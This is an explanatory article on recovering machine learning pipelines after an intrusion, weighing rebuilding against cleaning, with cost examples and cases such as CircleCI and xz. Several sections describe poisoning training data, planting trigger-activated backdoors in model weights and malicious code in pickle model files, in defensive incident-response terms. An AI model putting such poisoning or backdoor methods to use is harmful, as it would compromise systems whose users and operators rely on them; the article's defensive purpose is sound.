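# Recovering machine learning pipelines and models after a compromise: rebuilding versus cleaning

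## What a machine learning pipeline contains and what recovery must restore

A machine learning pipeline consists of the computers, programs and stored files that an organisation uses to train a model on data and then run it. The model is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, repeating this many thousands of times.

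When an intruder gets into a machine learning pipeline, the organisation must shut the intruder out and then decide whether to rebuild or clean each item the intruder could have reached. Rebuilding means discarding the item and making it again from inputs that the organisation believes predate the intrusion or lie outside it. Cleaning means keeping the item and removing whatever the intruder added or changed. Both options apply to servers, software packages, datasets and models, but the resources required and the chances of success vary greatly.

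### The layers, from machines to serving

Guides to machine learning operations usually divide a pipeline into stages of work. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), divides it into nine, from planning to monitoring, and describes attacks on each. For recovery, it is more useful to order the parts by dependence, with each layer relying on the layers beneath it.

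The lowest layer of the pipeline is the machines: servers with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training), the storage and network that join them into a cluster, and the servers that install and configure all the others. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can change any program or data that the machine handles, including data held only in memory. The damage spreads furthest from the configuration servers. *Recovery and Aftermath*, a chapter by Perry, O'Connor and colleagues that draws on practice at Google, advises that once an attacker has taken over such a server, every system that received its settings may need recovery too.

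A pipeline also depends on credentials, which are the passwords, access tokens and keys that people and programs use to prove who they are. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson, IBM X-Force Red) describes how an attacker could get them by tricking a data scientist into approving a login, finding a key in a public code repository, or copying tokens from an engineer's workstation. It also covers attackers who then use the credentials to steal models and datasets or to poison training data. Stealing a token alters no file in the pipeline, and the intruder can use it from elsewhere through the platform's ordinary interface. Even if an organisation wiped every server it owns, the intruder would still have access until someone revoked the token.

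Source code and packages form the layer above credentials, and a change to them affects every job that runs the code. Packages are ready-made software, much of it from outside the organisation, and a container image bundles a program with the packages it needs. OpenSSF describes an attack in which someone publishes a malicious package under a name close to that of an internal one, and the automated build system fetches the wrong package. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, cites a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library and its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

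An intruder can make a model behave as they want by altering its training data, without touching any software. This is called poisoning. In one of OpenSSF's scenarios, forged entries in a spam dataset train a filter to pass malicious email. In another, which is harder to spot, the attacker edits the configuration file that sets how much data comes from each source, changing an even split to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully checked source. Every record in the dataset is still genuine, so a comparison with a good copy of the data would find nothing wrong. Recovery therefore has to cover the settings as well as the training data. It also has to cover the test data, because poisoned test data can let a faulty model pass its checks.

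A training job takes code and data and produces checkpoints. A checkpoint holds the model's weights and the training program's state, saved part-way through so that training can resume. Each stretch of training starts from the previous stretch's weights, so tampering on one day can affect every later checkpoint. OpenSSF gives the example of an insider who swaps the starting weights for a subtly altered version just before a scheduled retraining. The job then runs with no visible error.

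Finished models go into a store, often called a registry, and from there to serving, the machines and programs that answer users' requests. An intruder who can write to the store can replace an approved model after it has passed all its tests. The altered model then reaches users and affects any new model that starts from it. An intruder in the serving system can swap the running model or change the filters around it, but most of these changes don't spread to other parts of the pipeline.

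Some harm, however, does travel back down the pipeline. Many pipelines collect data from live use and retrain on it automatically. OpenSSF describes an attacker who feeds mislabelled samples into that stream, so that interference with serving poisons the training data. Model files can also carry harm down, because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can hold code alongside the weights that runs when someone loads the file. Hawkins and Thompson mention an attack in which more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, each contained code that opened a remote connection for the attacker. If an organisation rebuilds a server and then loads an unchecked checkpoint on it, it may have to rebuild the server again.

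### Why recovery runs from the bottom up

An artefact is any stored product of the pipeline, such as a package, a container image, a version of a dataset, a checkpoint or a final model. It is no more trustworthy than whatever produced it. A model depends on its data, the training code, the packages that code uses, the machine that ran the training job and anyone who had the credentials to change any of these.

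Recovery therefore starts with the lowest layer that the attacker reached. Perry and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has taken over several laptops and the server that configures them. Rebuilding the laptops first would be wasted effort, because the server would reapply the attacker's settings. They suggest creating an isolated network, putting a fresh operating system on the configuration server, configuring it by hand and only then using it to set up new machines. Likewise, if the attacker has modified the program that restores backups, the organisation has to repair that program before it restores any data.

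Retraining a model on a machine that an intruder still controls can reproduce the compromise. Suppose a company finds that its mail filter lets through any message containing a certain phrase. It deletes the model, restores the training data from a verified offline copy and retrains for three weeks. But the intruder still has administrator rights on the training machine, and a program there mixes mislabelled messages into the data as the training job reads it into memory. The file on disk never changes, so every check on it succeeds, and the new model lets through the same messages. OpenSSF describes a similar outcome when an attacker tampers with the code of an automated training pipeline, so that each retrained model misclassifies inputs containing the attacker's chosen pattern.

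Some of what sits above a compromised layer can still be usable. A checkpoint saved before the intrusion came from a machine that was still sound, and the organisation can use it if it can show that nobody has altered it since.

### Known-good, and the evidence for it

An item is known-good if there is evidence that nobody altered it, and that evidence was kept where the intruder could not reach it. Otherwise, the intruder may have edited the evidence too.

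The simplest evidence that a file is unchanged is its hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if any bit does. An engineer who recorded a checkpoint's hash on day 10 can compute it again on day 55 and compare the two. If the recorded hash was stored in the same folder as the checkpoint, a match proves little, because an intruder who replaced the checkpoint could have replaced the hash too.

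A signature makes that substitution harder. The signer combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. But an intruder who has copied the secret key, or who controls the signing machine, can produce valid signatures for altered files.

Hashes and signatures can reveal only changes made after a file was hashed or signed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such checks confirm only that data matches its source, and will not reveal changes made before publication. A dataset that was poisoned from the start will still match its hash. A provenance record covers more of the history, because it is a signed statement of an artefact's inputs, the process that made it and when it was made. With a series of these records, an organisation can trace an artefact's lineage, the chain of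 data, code and earlier models from which it descends, and so find every model that used a suspect dataset.

### Why a model is harder to recover than a program

Engineers can compile an ordinary program from its source code in minutes, so if they have any doubt about the compiled file, it makes sense to discard it and recompile on an uncompromised machine. They can also read the source code, and for some software they can compile it twice and check that the results match bit for bit.

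Retraining a large model may take weeks of continuous work on an expensive cluster. Inspecting the weights is a poor substitute, because they are millions or billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction that an engineer could find and delete. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that the complex structure of models makes malicious changes hard to detect before testing.

Testing can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. A model with a backdoor can perform normally on every ordinary test, and an engineer who does not know the trigger may never try it. The organisation can therefore have a suspect model that works well and is expensive to replace, with no direct way to establish that it is safe. Whether later treatment can reliably remove a backdoor has to be tested by experiment.

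### The standard stages of incident response

The usual reference for handling an intrusion is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 edition had a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced the cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons feed into all six at any time. Nelson and colleagues explain that the older cycle suited incidents that were over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

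Three terms from the older cycle remain in use within the new functions. Containment stops the incident from spreading. Eradication removes the intruder's footholds and ways in, for example by deleting malware and disabling stolen accounts. Recovery restores normal operation.

For recovery, Nelson and colleagues list restoring from clean backups, rebuilding systems, replacing compromised files with clean versions, installing patches and changing passwords. They add that hardware may need to be replaced when the attacker is highly sophisticated and the full scope of the attack remains unclear. They ask organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and to weigh speed, precision and reliability when deciding, for instance, whether to restore only the affected files or all of them. They deliberately left detailed technical procedures out of the revision because these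 change too often and differ too much between organisations. The revision also has no instructions specific to models.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, dated 27 October 2025, adds tasks for AI systems to each of NIST's six functions. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS.

| Function | Meaning in Nelson and colleagues | Examples of AI tasks in CoSAI |
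|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy and policy for managing risk | Rules on who may put new weights into production |
| Identify | Understanding of current risks | Inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies |
| Protect | Safeguards against those risks | Encryption of checkpoints; minimal access rights |
| Detect | Discovery and analysis of possible attacks | Monitoring and telemetry |
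| Respond | Action on a detected incident | Switch to safe snapshots; revocation of leaked keys; removal of root causes |
| Recover | Restoration of assets and operations | Recreation or retraining from trusted baselines; tests before return to service |

A snapshot is a stored copy of a machine, dataset or model as it was at one moment.

The Recover entry points towards rebuilding, since it tells organisations to "recreate or retrain from trusted baselines". The framework's table of eradication procedures is more mixed. For data, it lists removing the poisoned records, which is cleanup. For models, it lists rolling back to secure versions, which means returning to an earlier snapshot or checkpoint and continuing from it. It also lists strengthening guardrails, the controls that restrict what a model may take in or put out.

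An organisation could combine several of these measures, for example by removing the poisoned records and then retraining on the rest, but CoSAI gives no rule for choosing among them. The closest it comes is advising, elsewhere in the framework, retraining if the breach involved training data. It does not say how far back to start, or what to do when the evidence cannot show whether the intruder touched the data. The tests in the Recover entry do not resolve this either. They cover robustness and bias, followed by thresholds for performance and fairness that a model with an inactive backdoor could meet.

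### The example run

In a hypothetical case, a company is training a model on 1,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, or $48,000 a day. It saves a checkpoint at the end of each day. At the end of day 55, the company discovers an intruder in its cluster, and the earliest trace investigators can find dates from day 41.

By then the company has spent $2.64 million on computing. It has 40 checkpoints from before the earliest trace and 15 from day 41 onwards.

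| Course of action | Training to repeat | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the day-55 checkpoint, with or without cleaning | None | None for retraining |
| Roll back to the day-40 checkpoint | 15 days | $720,000 |
| Start again from the beginning | 55 days | $2,640,000 |

These sums leave out staff time, machine repairs and the cost of a late release. They also assume that the intruder first got in on day 41. Dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery, is at least two weeks here and may be longer, because the earliest surviving trace may not be the intruder's first act. If the intruder arrived on day 30, the day-40 checkpoint is as suspect as the day-55 one, and the company would have to go back to day 29 and repeat 26 days of training for $1,248,000.

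## Preserving evidence and dating the intrusion

The date of the intrusion determines how much training the company in the example has to repeat. The evidence for that date is on the machines the company wants to wipe, in their logs, their memory and the files the intruder touched. The company should copy this evidence before anyone reinstalls or deletes anything.

### What to copy before wiping anything

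The first step is to stop the pipeline from destroying evidence. Some scheduled jobs on training clusters delete old logs, remove old checkpoints to free storage, or overwrite yesterday's dataset with today's. Suppose a team keeps the last 30 daily snapshots of a dataset and finds an intruder at the end of day 55. Its oldest snapshot is from day 26. If nobody turns off the deletion rule and the investigation takes two weeks, the oldest snapshot left will be from day 40. Scheduled retraining should stop too, because it can build new models from altered data and overwrite a model that investigators haven't copied yet.

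Investigators usually copy memory first, because its contents disappear when a machine loses power. Some intrusions leave little evidence anywhere else. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes BRICKSTORM, a malware family that runs in the memory of network appliances. These devices have little storage and can't run ordinary security tools, so investigators often find few traces. Memory can also contain secrets the intruder wanted. CircleCI (2023), a company that runs automated software builds for other firms, found that an intruder had taken encryption keys from a running process and could therefore potentially read the company's stored encrypted data.

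After capturing memory, the team copies whole disks and then logs, including those held by outside services such as the cloud provider and the code host. It also needs the datasets, the configuration files that control how jobs use them, and every checkpoint, including those it expects to discard. A suspect checkpoint is evidence of what the intruder did, and engineers may later want to compare it with a retrained one. If a dataset is too large to copy quickly, the team can record the hash of each file and block writes to the dataset until it has made a copy.

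The copies belong in a separate account with its own administrators and logins, so that credentials stolen from the pipeline don't work there. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident response business, describes attackers who find an organisation's backups and delete them. It also describes intruders who clear system logs and disguise changes to files, including by altering timestamps. Mandiant recommends sending logs to a central store immediately and raising an alert if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. Deleted workflow records left a gap in the evidence at LiteLLM, a software library for calling language models.

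Perry and colleagues advise either destroying backups that contain the intruder's changes or quarantining them for later analysis. Quarantine is the better choice until the team has dated the intrusion, because an old backup may contain the only surviving copy of an early change. The team should make sure nobody restores from a quarantined backup by mistake.

### Evicting the intruder now or later

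While the team copies evidence, the intruder may still be active. Perry and colleagues give an example in which investigators find six compromised systems but can't tell how the attacker got in. The recovery team rebuilds all six. The attacker, who is still on a seventh system, sees the six go offline and destroys whatever else is within reach. Perry and colleagues report that incident responders now generally agree on waiting until they fully understand an attack before ejecting the attacker. The exception is an attacker who is already doing something dangerous, such as stealing sensitive data or destroying systems.

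Mandiant's figures support acting faster in some cases. One criminal group often breaks in and passes its access to another, which carries out the main attack. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore advises removing an intruder during the initial break-in, before anyone starts working through the network by hand. This advice is more useful for a newly infected laptop than for a training cluster where an intruder has been present for two weeks and may have several other ways back in.

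If the company in the example keeps training so as not to alert the intruder, each day of waiting also costs $48,000 in computing and produces a checkpoint that the company will probably discard. Pausing the run avoids producing more suspect checkpoints, and it may not alert the intruder, because large training runs often stop for hardware faults.

A reasonable middle course is to protect what the company can't replace before doing anything the intruder would notice. The team copies evidence and known-good checkpoints to storage the intruder can't reach, keeps investigating while the intruder appears quiet, and then cuts off every account and machine known to be compromised at the same time. If the intruder starts copying weights or deleting files, the team cuts access immediately and accepts that it may have missed some of the intruder's access.

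The team also has to hide its plans. Perry and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to read the organisation's email, bug tracker, code changes and calendars. They suggest setting up a new messaging system on newly bought machines, and starting with notecards on a wall if necessary. They also recommend that different people handle the investigation and the recovery, and that the investigators check that each recovery plan will stop the attack.

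### The EU rule on altering a system

For some AI systems, European law also limits what a provider may change during an investigation. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes certain AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. They must report any serious incident, meaning one that leads to:

- death or serious harm to health
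- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An intrusion that has led to none of these doesn't count, however much of the pipeline it reached.

Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to investigate without delay. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the paragraph doesn't require it to wait for their permission.

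The wording refers to investigations, so it is arguable whether it covers a repair such as a rollback. The law firm Latham & Watkins, summarising the Commission's draft guidance, describes a broader ban on changing the system during the investigation in ways that could affect later analysis, unless the provider informs the authorities. The cautious course is to inform the authorities and keep a copy of the old weights before replacing them. The provider can report before it has finished dating the intrusion, because the first report may be incomplete. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for the most serious cases.

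Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not postpone Article 73. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, and the Omnibus largely exempts systems already on the market before the later dates unless their design then changes significantly. Article 73 may therefore bind few providers until the postponed rules apply.

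### Working out when the intrusion began

Investigators date an intrusion by looking for its earliest trace in each independent log. Logs are independent if different systems keep them, so that an intruder who controls one system can't edit them all. The table gives invented details for the example run.

| Log | Days covered | Earliest trace as recorded | Clock error | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
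| Logins | 26 to 55 | Day 44, 09:10 | None | Day 44, 09:10 |
| Network traffic | 42 to 55 | Day 42, 00:05 | None | Day 42, 00:05 |
| Storage access | 1 to 55 | Day 42, 00:20 | 50 minutes fast | Day 41, 23:30 |

Investigators next correct the times in the logs. Machines' clocks can drift apart, and some machines record local time while others record universal time. To measure the difference, investigators find an event that appears in two logs, such as a file transfer, and compare its timestamps. Here the storage server's clock was 50 minutes fast. The correction moves the earliest trace of the intruder from day 42 to half an hour before the end of day 41, just before the training job saved that day's checkpoint. Without the correction, the company might have resumed from the day-41 checkpoint, believing it predated the intruder. Once the times agree, investigators can merge the logs into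 a single sequence of events. Hugging Face reconstructed such a sequence of an intruder's actions in its own systems.

Investigators then ask what could have happened before each log began, or without leaving a trace in it. The network log starts on day 42 and first shows traces of the intruder five minutes later, so the intruder's traffic may well have started earlier. The intruder was reading files on day 41, but the login log shows nothing suspicious until day 44, which suggests that the intruder was using a stolen token. Any earlier use of that token might look like an employee's ordinary work, even in the storage log, which covers the whole run.

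The result is therefore the latest possible start date. The intruder was inside by 23:30 on day 41 and may have been there for much longer. New evidence may reveal an earlier start, but a later one is possible only if the day-41 trace is a mistake.

### CircleCI: a start date from several sources

CircleCI had enough records to date the intrusion into its systems closely. On 16 December 2022, malware infected an engineer's laptop and stole a session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in. The antivirus software did not detect the malware. The cookie let the intruder impersonate the engineer remotely, even though the account used two-factor authentication. CircleCI believes that the intruder explored its production systems on 19 December. On 22 December, the intruder stole customers' keys and tokens, the last unauthorised activity in CircleCI's records.

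CircleCI discovered none of this until 29 December, 13 days after the laptop infection, when a customer reported suspicious activity on its GitHub account. On 31 December, CircleCI began replacing all its customers' GitHub tokens, before it knew whether the intruder had affected other customers. By 4 January it had traced how the intruder got in. It shut down the engineer's access that afternoon, and six hours later it finished replacing the production machines that might have been exposed.

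The dates came from authentication, network and monitoring tools, and from system logs and analyses supplied by partner companies. The partners' records are especially useful because an intruder in CircleCI's systems would not normally be able to edit them. CircleCI also hired outside specialists to check its findings, but the published account is its own.

Even with this evidence, CircleCI revised the date from which it told customers to check their logs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach* reproduces the company's 4 January email to customers, which gave the date as 21 December. In its later incident report, CircleCI moved the date back to 16 December as a precaution, although it had no evidence of activity affecting customers before 19 December. A customer who had relied on the email might have trusted a snapshot from 20 December, when the intruder had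 already been in CircleCI's production systems for a day.

### Dwell time and how long backups last

CircleCI's 13 days are close to the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations during 2025, which was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In the example run, discovery also came just over 14 days after the earliest trace.

The median was far higher, at 122 days, for espionage groups and North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days. That figure is a mean, so a few very long cases may have raised it, and it isn't directly comparable with the medians.

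The overall median is probably too low for an intruder who wants to alter a model without anyone noticing. It includes ransomware attacks, in which the attackers want the victim to know, and in 44% of those cases the attackers revealed the intrusion. Mandiant's figures also come only from intrusions that someone discovered and asked it to investigate. A company worried about poisoning should plan for a figure nearer the one for espionage. If the intruder in the example run had gone unnoticed for 122 days, the intrusion would have begun 67 days before training, and none of the 55 checkpoints would predate it.

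These figures matter because organisations delete old logs and backups. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard retention period for logs, which is too short to capture the start of a 122-day intrusion. Backup retention depends on each organisation's policy. Thirty days of snapshots would usually reach back past the start of a 14-day intrusion, but even 90 days would be too short for one of 122 days. A year of snapshots would cover the 122 days but not the 393.

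Keeping every checkpoint from a large training run for over a year would be expensive, since each can take up terabytes. The organisation could spend less by keeping daily checkpoints for a month, weekly ones for several months and monthly ones after that. It would still have old checkpoints to restore, though it would have to repeat more training if it used one. Hashes and logs take up much less space, so there is less reason to delete them early.

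### Tracing forward from each touched point

To determine what the company should replace, investigators need to find the start date and everything later made from each item the intruder could have changed. Suppose the intruder had write access to the company's package store on day 41. Investigators would list the container images that include packages from that store, the training and data-processing jobs that ran in those images, and the datasets and checkpoints those jobs produced. They would also list any new model that another team had started from one of those checkpoints.

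Distinguishing read access from write access can considerably shorten the list of suspect jobs and models. An intruder who could only read a dataset may have stolen it, but models trained on it are no less trustworthy. If a compromised account had permission to write to a folder and the records can't show whether it did, the company has to assume it did. Without records of each job's inputs, the company also has to suspect every job that could have used the folder.

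Perry and colleagues add that investigators should look for other places where the same attack would have worked. If an attacker exploited a flaw on one web server and 20 others run the same software, investigators should check those 20 too. The search can turn up an earlier intrusion. If investigators find an altered package from day 38, they have to move the start date back and trace forward again from there.

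Some of the evidence may be outside the organisation. CircleCI found that the intruder had taken customers' keys, but it could not tell whether anyone had used them on the customers' other systems. It gave customers the internet addresses the intruder had used and the names of the malicious files so they could search their own records. When it published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to such systems.

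### Evidence for a pre-compromise snapshot

A backup is "pre-compromise" only if the intruder had no access when the system made it and nobody has changed it since. Engineers often use the label because the backup's date is earlier than the first known trace of the intruder. That date is weak evidence for both conditions, because intruders can alter timestamps and the intrusion may have begun before the first known trace. An independently stored hash can show whether the backup has changed, but the company has to rely on its investigation to determine whether the intruder already had access at the time of the backup.

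If investigators can't determine when an attacker changed something, Perry and colleagues say the organisation may need to rebuild large parts of its infrastructure from scratch. Rebuilding a model is very expensive, so the organisation needs to estimate how likely it is that the intrusion began earlier than the evidence shows.

Suppose investigators in the example run estimate a 20% chance that access began before the end of day 40, a 5% chance that it began before the end of day 20, and a 1% chance that it began before training started. These numbers are invented.

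| Where training restarts | Chance that the intruder was already inside | Training to repeat | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-40 checkpoint | 20% | 15 days | $720,000 |
| Day-20 checkpoint | 5% | 35 days | $1,680,000 |
| The beginning | 1% | 55 days | $2,640,000 |

These figures are cumulative. The 20% combines a 15% chance that access began between day 21 and day 40, a 4% chance that it began in the first 20 days, and a 1% chance that it began before the run. The remaining 80% is the chance that it began on day 41. Although the day-40 checkpoint predates the first trace, which appeared on day 41, there is a 20% chance that it came from a cluster the intruder could already reach.

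An intruder who arrived on day 35 may have spent the following week looking around without tampering with anything, in which case the day-40 checkpoint would be sound. But the percentages leave out the risk that an intruder who arrived on day 41 went back and altered the stored day-40 file. The company would need an independently stored hash to rule that out.

In a real investigation, the estimates would depend on the quality of the logs and on who the intruder seems to be. Complete login records from before the run, kept by an outside service, would lower them. Signs of an espionage group should raise them sharply. The median dwell time for such groups is 122 days, so a 1% chance of access before training would be far too low.

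### xz: when the attacker was a trusted maintainer

Investigators can have complete records and still be unsure which version was the last good one. In March 2024, engineers learned that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems, contained a backdoor, which in ordinary software means hidden code that gives an attacker a way in. The person who added it used the name Jia Tan and had been a co-maintainer of the project since 2022. Every change had come through an account with permission to make it.

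The attacker's side also used ordinary channels to spread the new version. In Launchpad's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, someone claiming to be a maintainer asked Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt 5.6.1 because it fixed a bug. The page now has a warning that the request was an attempt to include a backdoor.

Debian, another Linux distribution, responded quickly. Its changelog records that the security team went back to xz-utils 5.4.5 on 28 March. But in Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, an engineer described this as an emergency stopgap. The team knew which versions activated the backdoor, but not everything the code did or whether the attacker had made preparatory changes in earlier versions. Gentoo, a third distribution, had apparently gone back to 5.4.2, and Debian's own stable release was still using 5.4.1.

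*XZ 5.6.x are backdoored and present in many systems* (jpluimers, 2024) quotes a proposal to Debian to go back further, to version 5.3.1, to remove all the attacker's changes. This would have undone later security fixes, which someone would have had to reapply. It would also have broken at least three other packages that relied on newer features, including dpkg, the program Debian uses to install software.

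In a note on Launchpad, a packager argued that a more recent version, 5.4.6, should be safe because the backdoor relied on a feature that XZ Utils did not have until 5.5.1alpha. This is a good argument about the backdoor that engineers had found, but it doesn't rule out some other change by the same person, the possibility that worried the engineers who wanted to go back further.

In June 2024, Debian's development version moved forward to XZ Utils 5.6.2, in which the project had removed the backdoor. Debian had therefore begun with a rollback and ended with cleanup. Cleanup was possible because people could read the source code and review the attacker's contributions one by one.

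Better logs would not have settled the argument about versions, because investigators could see when Jia Tan's changes began but couldn't tell from an access record which of them were harmful. The company in the example run would have the same problem if the trace on day 41 led to one of its own data engineers. The engineer's access would have begun when they joined, perhaps years before the run, and the company would have to review everything they had changed in the code, settings and data.

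## Rebuilding or cleaning machines and replacing credentials

Once investigators have copied the evidence and estimated when the intrusion began, the company can start work on each machine, either reinstalling everything or removing only what the intruder added. It also has to replace any passwords, keys and tokens the intruder may have copied, because rebuilding a machine doesn't revoke them.

### The case for rebuilding

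Perry and colleagues describe a team that has found an attacker's malware on three systems and must either delete it or reinstall the systems. Deleting the malware is quicker, but it leaves behind any other kinds the attacker installed that the team doesn't know about. Perry and colleagues conclude that reinstalling from known-good images is usually the best solution.

An intruder with administrator rights can also interfere with the search. Tools that list running programs get that list from the operating system, and an altered operating system can leave out the intruder's programs. Software that hides an intruder in this way is called a rootkit. Engineers can get around some rootkits by examining a copy of the disk on another machine, but they still have to recognise the malicious files among hundreds of thousands of others. Rebuilding discards all the intruder's changes, so engineers don't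 need to find each one. They only need an uncompromised installer and an uncompromised machine to run it from.

Jesper Johansson, then at Microsoft, made this argument in a 2004 column, *Help: I Got Hacked. Now What Do I Do?* He rejected patching, removing backdoors, running a virus scanner and reinstalling over the existing system, and concluded that the only way to clean a compromised machine was to erase it and start again. In December 2020, after attackers put a backdoor in SolarWinds Orion, a network-monitoring program, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told affected federal agencies to assume that the attackers had installed further footholds on the machines Orion monitored, and to rebuild those machines from trusted sources. But NIST's current guidance, by Nelson and colleagues, leaves the choice to the organisation.

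An attack in March 2026 on Trivy, a free program that checks software for known security flaws, shows why removing known malware may not be enough. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, describes an infected version that installed a second program on developers' machines. The second program regularly checked a remote address for more code to run. Aqua tells developers to find and remove it, but also reports that by 22 March the address was supplying code that the attackers kept revising. Removing the program stops new downloads but doesn't undo whatever earlier downloads did. If a machine was still running the program on 22 March, reinstalling the machine's operating system would be safer.

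### The case for cleaning

The main argument for cleaning is that it causes less downtime. Suppose the company in the example run could clean its cluster in one day or rebuild it in three, and pays for the GPUs whether or not it uses them. The two extra days would cost $96,000. If cleaning misses a foothold and the intruder tampers with training again, the company may have to repeat 15 days of work at a cost of $720,000. Rebuilding is cheaper if it reduces the chance of having to repeat that work by more than about 13 percentage points ($96,000 divided by $720,000). This calculation leaves out the risk that the intruder steals the model, which would strengthen the case for rebuilding.

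Some systems can't be offline for even three days. Perry and colleagues give the example of a vital database that would take several weeks to rebuild. The organisation can keep it running on a separate network that restricts what it may send and receive. Perry and colleagues warn that people may forget the database is compromised and reconnect it, especially if a measure planned for two weeks lasts six months. They suggest putting bright stickers on isolated hardware and monitoring the main network for that hardware's addresses.

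Reinstalling also destroys evidence. If there isn't time to copy every disk first, the company can fit new disks and store the old ones.

Some machines are harder to recover because nobody knows how to rebuild them. Research clusters can depend on drivers, libraries and settings that an engineer installed by hand years ago, and that engineer may have left. Perry and colleagues recommend introducing standard images and automated configuration during the recovery, even if the first version is rough. As a temporary measure, the company can remove the malware it knows about and isolate the old machine while engineers work out how to build a new one.

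Rebuilding can also restore the flaw that let the intruder in. Many organisations install machines from a "golden image", a stored copy of a fully configured system, and an old image may contain the vulnerable software. Perry and colleagues advise updating these images before the machines go back online. This risk isn't a reason to prefer cleaning, because a cleaned machine also has the flaw until someone patches it.

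Cleaning is easiest to justify when the intruder had only ordinary user rights and logs from another system show what they changed. If the intruder had administrator rights, the company should rebuild unless it has no practical way to do so.

### Rebuilding a training cluster in order

Suppose the example company's cluster has 125 servers with eight GPUs each, and the intruder had administrator rights on all of them. The engineers first need clean computers to work from. The intruder at CircleCI got in through an engineer's laptop, and anyone who controls such a laptop can copy each new password as the engineer types it. The company should buy new laptops or reinstall the operating system on existing ones, use them only for the recovery, and connect them to a new network with no route to the old cluster.

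The next step is to replace the identity system, which holds everyone's accounts and controls what each person or program may do. Restoring it from a recent backup could bring back accounts the intruder created. It is safer to set up a new system and add people from the staff list, starting with those doing the recovery. The new system also needs new signing keys. Other systems accept tokens signed with these keys as proof of identity, so an intruder with a copy of an old key could make valid tokens for any account.

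Once accounts work, engineers can rebuild the control plane, the servers that decide which jobs run on which machines. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running clusters, the control plane includes a database of job definitions, permissions and secrets. Copying the old database would copy anything the intruder had added, so engineers should start with an empty control plane and apply settings from the company's code repository. Before applying them, they should review every change since the last version they trust.

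The company should also review its older settings, because its own mistakes may be part of the danger. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes a shared account at Hugging Face that had full administrator rights on several clusters because of a setup error. The intruder stole the account's credential and used those rights. An exact rebuild of the clusters would have reproduced the error.

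The worker machines, which do the training, come next. Engineers make one image with a patched operating system, graphics drivers and training software. They install it on a few servers, run a short job whose result they already know, and then install it on the rest. They must erase each old server before it joins the new cluster, because one infected worker could attack the others from inside. The first batch can run tests while engineers prepare the next, so the company doesn't have to wait until all 125 servers are ready.

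Engineers restore jobs last. They review each job's definition and leave out any job that nobody in the company recognises. They give the first jobs read-only access to the data and no access to the internet. If a job tries to contact an unknown address, the network blocks and records the attempt. The company should resume the training run only after these tests, from a checkpoint it can show is good.

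If a cloud provider runs the control plane, the company can delete the cluster and create another, which is much faster. But it should create the new one in a new cloud account, because the intruder may have added users or permissions to the old account that would also apply to the new cluster.

### What reinstalling leaves in place

Reinstalling an operating system replaces what is on a machine's main disk, but an intruder can leave a way back in elsewhere.

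| Item | Where it is | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device | Chips on the motherboard, GPUs, network cards and drives | Reinstall the manufacturer's signed version |
| Management controller | A small separate computer inside each server | Reinstall its firmware, reset its settings and change its passwords |
| Shared storage | Other machines on the network | Attach it read-only and check it for programs, startup scripts and login keys |
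| Notebooks, documents that combine text with code | Shared storage or a notebook server | Review the code and discard saved sessions and plug-ins |
| Scheduled jobs | The control plane, cloud account or code host | List them in each place and recreate only those with a known owner |
| List of devices on the private network | The service that manages the network | Remove every device and enrol the clean ones again |

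Management controllers need particular care in a training cluster, because engineers use them to switch servers on and off and to install operating systems remotely. A controller keeps working while the server's main system is off. An intruder who controls one could alter the server again after engineers reinstall its operating system.

Firmware is difficult to check because the usual way to find a device's firmware version is to query the firmware itself. Some machines have hardware that checks the signature of each piece of software as the system starts. Perry and colleagues say that restarting such a machine is enough to return it to a known-good state. But the check covers only software in the startup sequence, so it would not detect a stolen password or a malicious notebook on shared storage.

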